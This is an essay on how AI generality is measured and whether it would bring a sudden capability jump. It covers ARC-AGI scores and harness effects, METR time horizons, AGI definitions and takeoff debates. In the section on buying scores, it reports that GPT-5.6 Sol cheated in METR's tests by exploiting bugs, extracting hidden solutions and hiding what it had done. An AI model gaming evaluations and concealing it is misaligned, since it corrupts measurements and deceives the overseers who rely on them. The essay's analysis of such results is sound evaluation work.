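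The same problem affects tests that don't involve imitation. People are much better at recognising faces than other kinds of object, and evolution probably specialised them for learning human languages too. A system can be general without matching people at these things, just as people can be general without matching bats at hearing. If "human-level" means matching people at everything, a system could be general, and useful for AI research, years before it qualified. Anyone waiting for it to reach that level would be falsely reassured.

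Some of these special skills might contribute to general ability. People use spatial intuition in geometry, and they learn much of what they know by understanding other people. French thought that any intelligence would need some network of unconscious associations, though not a human one. But a system that lacks a skill may be able to make up for it. The chess programs that first beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents did, and won because they searched far more moves. A poor score on one human skill is therefore evidence against generality only if the system has no other way to do what people use the skill for.

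### What people find hard

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or solve intelligence-test problems as well as adults, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, since our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. We notice the effort of long division but not the work the brain does to cross a room, so how hard a task feels depends more on our brains than on the task.

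Examiners test abilities that people find hard and assume the ones that people find easy, so if Moravec is right, exams will tend to overstate what machines can do. In 2023, for example, the American amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any professional. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, a danger that a competent club player would have seen. No human player as strong as the program would have this weakness, so people had no reason to suspect it from the program's results against strong opponents.

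There are similar reports about recent language models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's summary of users' impressions, not a measurement.

Such contrasts need care because a low score can partly reflect the software used to run the test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, yet scored 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wondered how such a model could solve fewer than one in ten games that he and his readers could beat with reasonable ease. This was partly because the software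 connecting the model to the games discarded its reasoning after every move. Most people would also struggle with a puzzle if they forgot their plan after each move. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old material when it grew too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The remaining gap was still large.

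Moravec's explanation is less certain than his observation. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet programs reached human scores on it well before they could write a decent essay. The supply of training material may matter more than a skill's evolutionary age. Machines learn quickly where people have recorded many examples, or where software can check the answers, as it can in much of coding and mathematics.

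On either account, human effort is a poor guide to how hard very different tasks are for machines. It is more useful within one field. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for the systems, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, much longer tasks were hardly any harder. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

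### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to measure how well a system handles new problems rather than how much it knows. They require no schooling and very little language, and they assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. His foundation, ARC Prize, has produced three versions.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be "fill every closed shape with yellow" or "move the blue block until it touches the red one". The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, with every square right. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format, but several rules interact or a rule depends on context. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays a turn-based game without instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

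| Version | Human results | AI scores in the early period | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Average of about 64% in a 2024 study | About 20% for the best entry in a 2020 contest | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Average of about 60%; at least two people solved each task | Below 5% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People solved every game | Below 1% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

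In the human column, "People solved every game" means that at least one person solved each game, as with Yampolskiy's union of all human minds, and no single person has to have solved them all. On the first two versions, the average participant missed more than a third of the tasks, so current models score well above the average person there.

ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level is

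(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for the level and one that needs 100 gets 1%. At launch, the baseline for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. By that standard a person who finished every level with half as many actions again would score only 44%. A score of a few per cent could thus mean that a system solved a good number of levels clumsily, which someone reading it as "solved one game in fifty" would miss.

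The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Reporters still quoted both in late October, as in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which it uses for all models, lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra did better at every reported level of reasoning effort and cost less because it could reuse earlier work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the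 model*, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on games it solved with both harnesses, and it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

That article's headline goes too far, because a harness that merely preserves what a model has worked out doesn't include instructions for playing. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness that did. It scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes the same distinction, rejecting harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use.

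Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the comparison. The Standard score is better for comparing models, since they all had the same equipment. The adapter score is better for comparing Astra with people, who keep their train of thought between moves. On that comparison Astra has no deficit left to measure. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and its president, Greg Kamradt, described this in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". (The comparison with the median person is easier than the one with the second-best of ten, so scores from March and September may not be on exactly the same scale.)

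This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, if efficiency is measured in moves, ignoring computation and earlier training. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no set of puzzle games could establish that. Its researchers say they are measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so when models close one gap they look for another. A low score on tasks that most people learn easily reveals a gap, provided the equipment isn't at fault, but a high score rules out only one possible gap. Critics could still call the search for new gaps moving the goalposts.

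### Why exams predict more about people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and even tended to be better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests. This is why a short exam can predict how well someone will do a job that barely resembles the exam.

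Language models' scores on different tests also correlate. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three groups of related abilities rather than a single general ability. They called the groups reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

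Even if models with higher exam scores also do better work, a given score may not mean the same for a machine as for a person. Suppose three models and three people take a law exam and then spend a month as a junior clerk, and a supervisor grades their work out of 100.

| | Law exam | Month as a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 5 |
| Model B | 80 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 15 |
| Person A | 70 | 60 |
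| Person B | 80 | 70 |
| Person C | 90 | 80 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated in both groups, and the exam correctly predicts that Model C will be a better clerk than Model A. But anyone who used the human results to predict Model C's work score would expect 80, and it gets 15. The correlation helps us rank models, but to learn how well a model with a given exam score will do a job, we have to test models in that job.

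The correlations could also come from model size and training data rather than general ability, since a larger model trained on more text will usually improve on every written test at once. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher, and they left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or only acquired expertise. Tests also can't correlate with an ability that every model lacks, so if no model in a sample can remember a conversation from last week, the data won't show that memory matters.

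### Buying the score

Developers can also raise a machine's score by training it for the test, even without cheating. Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill that comes from large amounts of relevant practice, but an ordinary benchmark score doesn't.

Claude Opus 5 may be an example. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. The article compares this result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and statistically tied with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics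 before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The pattern also fits a real improvement in reasoning that doesn't extend to every kind of game. A skill can be real even if it came from preparing for a test. The important question is how far it transfers, which has to be tested with tasks the developers couldn't have prepared for.

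Small tests are the easiest to influence. *How to game the METR plot* examined a well-known measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, the test had only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. A developer could train a model for those two fields, and passing one or two more tasks would raise the result considerably. The article doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but laboratories had commercial reasons to train for those fields anyway, which would have the same effect on the score.

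GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR tested it. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that this was the highest rate of cheating METR had recorded in a publicly tested model. As a result, METR's measure gave three very different values for the same model.

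### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which uses people's working time as a scale of difficulty. METR proceeds in three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of mostly software tasks. The average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, for example. If nobody finishes a task, METR estimates its length.
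2. An AI system attempts the same tasks, and software marks each attempt as a success or failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

This length is the 50% time horizon. It is not how long the system works, since a program may finish an eight-hour task in minutes. One can write the curve as

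p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is a number that describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the success rate is 1/2. For a rate of 80%, (t/h)<sup>b</sup> must be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4<sup>1/b</sup>.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting these figures into the formula gives b ≈ 0.58. If the time people take were a good guide to how hard tasks are for this model, the curve would be much steeper. With b = 5, for example, the 80% horizon would be about 3 hours 39 minutes. Part of the gap between the two horizons comes from luck in individual attempts, but its size shows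 that the model failed at many tasks that people finish quickly and succeeded at some that take them hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main weakness of current AI is unreliability. Extending the same curve to 99% gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but this number is too unreliable to take seriously because it depends entirely on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. This answers a question about the trend, but it doesn't help someone decide whether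 to leave a model unsupervised.

GPT-5.6 Sol's three values come from three ways of treating its cheating. The horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures, about 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A few attempts can have such an effect because only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. If a model completes nearly everything shorter than that, those five tasks and the assumed shape of the curve determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR considered none of the three values reliable.

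This problem can arise without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

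The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results. METR averages only successful attempts, which understates the models' horizons because the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the difference between one tester and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same.

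Another worry is that the tasks don't resemble real work closely enough. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the sample of human testers as small and unrepresentative, and repeats METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Software can score every task automatically. The tasks don't involve dealing with other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom carry a penalty for a mistake. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because completing longer software tasks is useful in itself and many real tasks are of this kind. But a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 16 hours. Marcus's counterexample is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

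METR has tried to address this in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

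OpenAI's internal results show a similar difference. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This would put their 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks at no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both how long the work would take and whether the agent had succeeded. Its researchers also give agents real tasks that depend on unwritten context. The technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about current AI. The chart may still be right about METR's tasks, but people go wrong when they use the human times on its vertical axis to predict how AI will do at other work that takes people equally long.

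### In defence of the human standard

Despite these problems, comparing machines with people makes sense because people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone agrees on. A definition that ignores them might depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, as the Legg–Hutter measure does. And if a system can't do something that every healthy adult does without effort, such as learning a new fact and remembering it, the system is worth examining more closely.

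*A Definition of AGI* is the most systematic attempt to use people as a standard. It requires an AI to match a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency, which rules out a system that excels only at exams. Its ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on which mental abilities tend to go together. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total score.

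| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The method is still useful because the table shows uneven abilities that an exam result would hide. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination never found in a healthy person.

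Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could get 9 points for speed and none for memory storage, although a system that can't retain anything new hardly seems generally intelligent. He adds that developers can compensate for missing memory with very long inputs or external search, which only imitates persistence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that, although the psychological theory has an independent origin, the people who apply it to AI choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and when to declare success. They also don't say whether a system has to use its abilities unprompted or only when a person tells it to.

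Psychologists derived the theory's domains from differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would never show up in their data, however important it was. The list could therefore omit basic abilities that examiners take for granted and machines may lack. The scoring can also understate a machine's ability. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that solves famous conjectures can't score any higher there.

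Reynolds's objection is an instance of a general problem with averages. Suppose that two systems each take four tests.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Vision | Memory | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System B | 100 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 38 | 5 |

The two systems have the same arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is higher for System A and is the right measure for a job in which every step has to succeed. If each score is the percentage chance of completing one step, and the steps are independent, System A finishes the whole job 13% of the time and System B only 2%. The minimum score is a stricter measure, suited to jobs limited by the weakest ability. But if System B can write everything down and look it up later, its poor memory may hardly matter, and System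 B is much better for a job that is mostly reasoning.

The stricter measures can hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so the geometric mean and the minimum are zero for both models. Those two measures therefore show no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although the total more than doubled.

Summarizing performance in a single number therefore requires an assumption about how far one ability can make up for another, and the right assumption depends on the job. A capability profile, which lists the score for each task, avoids making that assumption in advance. OpenAI published part of such a profile for its research agents in November 2026. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The mean is 46%, but the agents didn't perform at that level on any of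 the three tasks. Whether they could run a research project depends on which of these tasks it involves and whether a person can take over the ones where they usually fail.

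## Would becoming general cause a jump in capability?

An AI system could gain capabilities gradually, one task at a time. Some writers on AI risk instead expect that once a system becomes general, it will soon get much better at nearly everything, even if it never does any AI research. If they are right, a takeoff could begin without AI improving AI. Their claim is stronger than the claim that generality is all or nothing, since a system could become general all at once and gain very little from it.

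### The comparison with chimpanzees

People are closely related to chimpanzees but have achieved vastly more. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison to argue that AI could improve abruptly:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. People have no extra module for engineering, and the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger.
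2. Human brains reached that size through many small changes.
3. People have travelled to the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing remotely similar.
4. Small changes in a brain can therefore lead to an enormous change in what its owners achieve.
5. What happened with brains can probably happen with AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect. Adding a little uranium to a nuclear pile can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, although each atom behaves as before.

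Step 5 is the weakest because it doesn't specify which change in an AI corresponds to the change in the brain. Tripling the size of a language model doesn't seem to be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings in four years. The models became much more capable, but none of them improved on its predecessor by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that size is the decisive factor. They also suggest language, abstract thought, or a mixture of factors that all had to be good enough, and they admit that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI is to one.

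If capability depends on a mixture of factors, a single missing component, such as long-term memory, could hold back an otherwise capable system. Suppose that a long project requires five abilities, and the chance of finishing it is the product of the system's reliability at each. A system that is 95% reliable at four of them but only 2% reliable at remembering last week's work will finish 1.6% of its projects. If its memory also becomes 95% reliable, it will finish 77%, nearly 50 times as many.

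But this is a jump only if the component arrives suddenly. If the reliability of the system's memory rises from 10% to 25%, 50% and then 80%, the share of projects it finishes will rise from 8% to 20%, 41% and then 65%. Developers already know that memory is a weakness and can work on it directly, so gradual improvement is quite likely. The argument for a jump is stronger for a component that nobody has thought of, or one that doesn't work at all until it is complete.

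### A simple core of intelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that people have yet to discover the most important component. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and argues that language models lack it. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain:

1. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random settings and learns from experience.
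2. The design of the brain has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it didn't change much after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.
3. This one design, without modification, invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has a straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.
4. Nobody knows how the cortex works. A powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm is therefore waiting for someone to find it.

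Byrnes guesses that this algorithm could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming graphics card. Once it produced anything impressive, he thinks researchers would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years to turn it into superintelligence. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the scenario AI 2027. So he thinks takeoff could be sudden even without recursive self-improvement.

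An obvious objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found the algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come long after they first become possible, but he gives examples of some that did, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might have a short proof that no one has found despite a million-dollar prize.

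This answers the objection fairly well. The cortex is good evidence that a compact, general learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how fast the first artificial version would improve. A child who has the algorithm still needs about 20 years of experience and teaching to become an engineer. Some simple ideas in machine learning also took a long time to produce strong results. Convolutional networks could read handwritten digits by the end of the 1980s, but none won the ImageNet contest until 2012. Byrnes could reply that those networks needed faster chips, which a new algorithm would already have. But his figure of 0 to 30 person-years is still a guess, since nobody has seen the algorithm.

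### Evolution wasn't selecting for engineers

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress will probably be gradual because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone will therefore build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and those will already transform the world, so a more general system will have less left to change when it arrives.

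Chimpanzees look like a counterexample to gradual progress, since their brains are a slightly worse version of ours, yet they did not transform anything. Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. Evolution makes gradual progress on what it selects for, but other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. If a breeder chooses birds only for the colour of their feathers, their singing might improve suddenly in one generation, because nobody had preserved slight improvements earlier. A breeder who wanted good singers would have kept those improvements, and the singing would have improved steadily.

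AI developers do select for usefulness. If generality is very useful, they will accept a slow or expensive system to get some of it early. Christiano therefore expects the first general systems to be weak.

Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees also opened long after the human brain reached its present size. People who grew up without language, tools or teachers would achieve very little, however good their brains were. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* restates Christiano's argument as the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always been selecting for the ability to build up a culture. A comment on it explains why evolution didn't always do so. Evolution favours what increases fitness now, and culture doesn't increase fitness much in the short term, since being slightly better at learning from others is of little benefit to an animal whose companions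 know almost nothing.

Language models start with human culture because they learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the whole analogy, in which training plays the role of evolution and some faster process inside the AI plays the role of human learning. One important difference is that a model keeps what it learns in training, and developers can copy the model at once. Genes don't record what an animal learns during its life, so nearly all of that knowledge was lost until people could pass it on.

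Part of the analogy still holds. Most of what a language model works out in conversation with one user never reaches its other copies. If developers found a way to pool it, models might benefit in something like the way people did from culture. Culture can't fully explain the human case, either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra, so some change in the brain had to come first. The human case therefore suggests that a small change in a learner can have huge effects when it allows knowledge to accumulate, but that those effects can take thousands of years to appear.

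### The gap as a quantity to estimate

Whether general AI looks like a jump in capability also depends on how much more capable it is than the less general systems before it. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to estimate this gap. He starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and asks how much more it would take to do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to use the AI within a year.

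Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. He thinks anything from 10 to 100 million times as much is plausible.

His median forecast of about three years to cross this gap includes help from AI in research and in the wider economy. A simpler calculation in the report leaves that help out, so it is more relevant to whether generality alone would cause a jump. With human investment alone, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold later. It roughly triples each year on average, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. A gap of only a factor of 10 would close in less than a year and a half at the initial rate, which many people would call a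 jump. A gap of a factor of 100 million would take 20 years to close at the later rate.

This turns the dispute into a question about the size of the gap. But the model can't rule out a jump, because Davidson assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort and that researchers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods. Byrnes rejects the second assumption. Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, and he adjusted his personal forecast partly to allow for them. He gives a 10% chance that AI will go from 20% to 100% of tasks in under about four months. In the model's own results, the fastest 10% of cases take up to nearly ten months.

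### Yudkowsky's answers to Christiano

In the transcript Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies to Christiano's essay passage by passage. He agrees that weaker versions come first but denies that they have anything like the same effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but these were not just slower versions of it. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other methods, but AlphaFold 2 was. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology of the human brain but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world.

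He doesn't think the point about selection removes the problem. Evolution produced people by adding relatively few genes to an animal suited to a chimpanzee's way of life, and people could then master many new domains at once. Some possible designs must therefore gain a much wider range of abilities from a small change, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky finds it plausible that AI will become general while still simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he asks what will happen when developers see the exciting result and give the system 100 times as much computing power. Christiano's argument doesn't show that the next stage would take years. Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker systems would transform the economy first, since laws and institutions often prevent people from using technology that already works.

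Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows how much some small changes can do, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change suddenly. Developers who aim for generality from the start may gain its benefits in smaller steps, and he partly concedes this. He describes GPT-3 and MuZero, a program that learned several kinds of game, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", and says that the way we train networks fits Christiano's view somewhat better than evolution did. Since 2021, language models have become useful for many kinds of work while remaining unreliable at long projects, which is roughly the order of events Christiano expected.

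Yudkowsky can accept all this without changing his forecast. He expected economic growth to stay on its usual path until an AI suddenly ended the world, so years of ordinary progress neither contradict nor support his view.

### The record since GPT-4

If generality causes a jump in capability, progress should have sped up sharply at some point as AI systems became broader. No single test covers enough years to check this, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

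The method gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's description,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50% on it. A test's slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point. For example, ARC-AGI and a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

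*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method partly as a way to detect rapid accelerations in capability. The table shows some of the record scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
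| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch found one clear break in the trend. Record scores rose by 6 points a year among models that answer directly and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the new trend line was already nearly five points above the old one, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

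The exact date of the acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and estimated that progress became 90% faster.

This break is the best candidate in the data for a threshold effect. One change in training method improved scores on many tests, and working through a problem in steps is arguably part of what makes people general. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A threshold of generality should have helped with those too. The effect was also mild compared with the human case. The rate of progress roughly doubled, then held steady for nearly two years while models got better at using software, interpreting images and working without supervision. At the end of August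 2026 the record score was about two and a half points below the trend line, so this growing breadth had not brought a second break.

Linear growth on the index can correspond to exponential growth on another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, and that the tests depend on the AI models. For example, people write new tests when the old ones become too easy. The index and METR's measure might therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because of the same measurement flaw.

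The index also measures overall performance rather than breadth. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty. It therefore estimates four separate abilities. A system could improve greatly in one of the four and gain only a few points overall. So the record is good evidence against a large, sudden rise in test scores up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about what the systems could achieve in the world.

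### "Current models are not yet general"

Defenders of the jump can reply that no current model is general, so the record covers only the period before the threshold. Byrnes says that AGI should be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help, and he expects that language models will never do this. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that even Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes enthusiastically about AI, qualified his claim in November 2026, calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

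The reply is logically sound, because data from before a threshold can't refute a claim about what happens after it. But its defenders need a way to tell whether a system has become general without checking whether its capability has jumped.

An exchange on an AI alignment forum shows how hard this question is to settle. One participant, who held that generality is all or nothing, expected an intelligence explosion soon after a system became general. Another asked how he could tell that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022, wasn't general already. The questioner thought one could probably use it to build a system that, like people, could invent new ways to solve problems, try them out and keep the ones that work, although the system would be too expensive to be worth using. If such systems existed and no explosion followed, would the first participant's claim be false?

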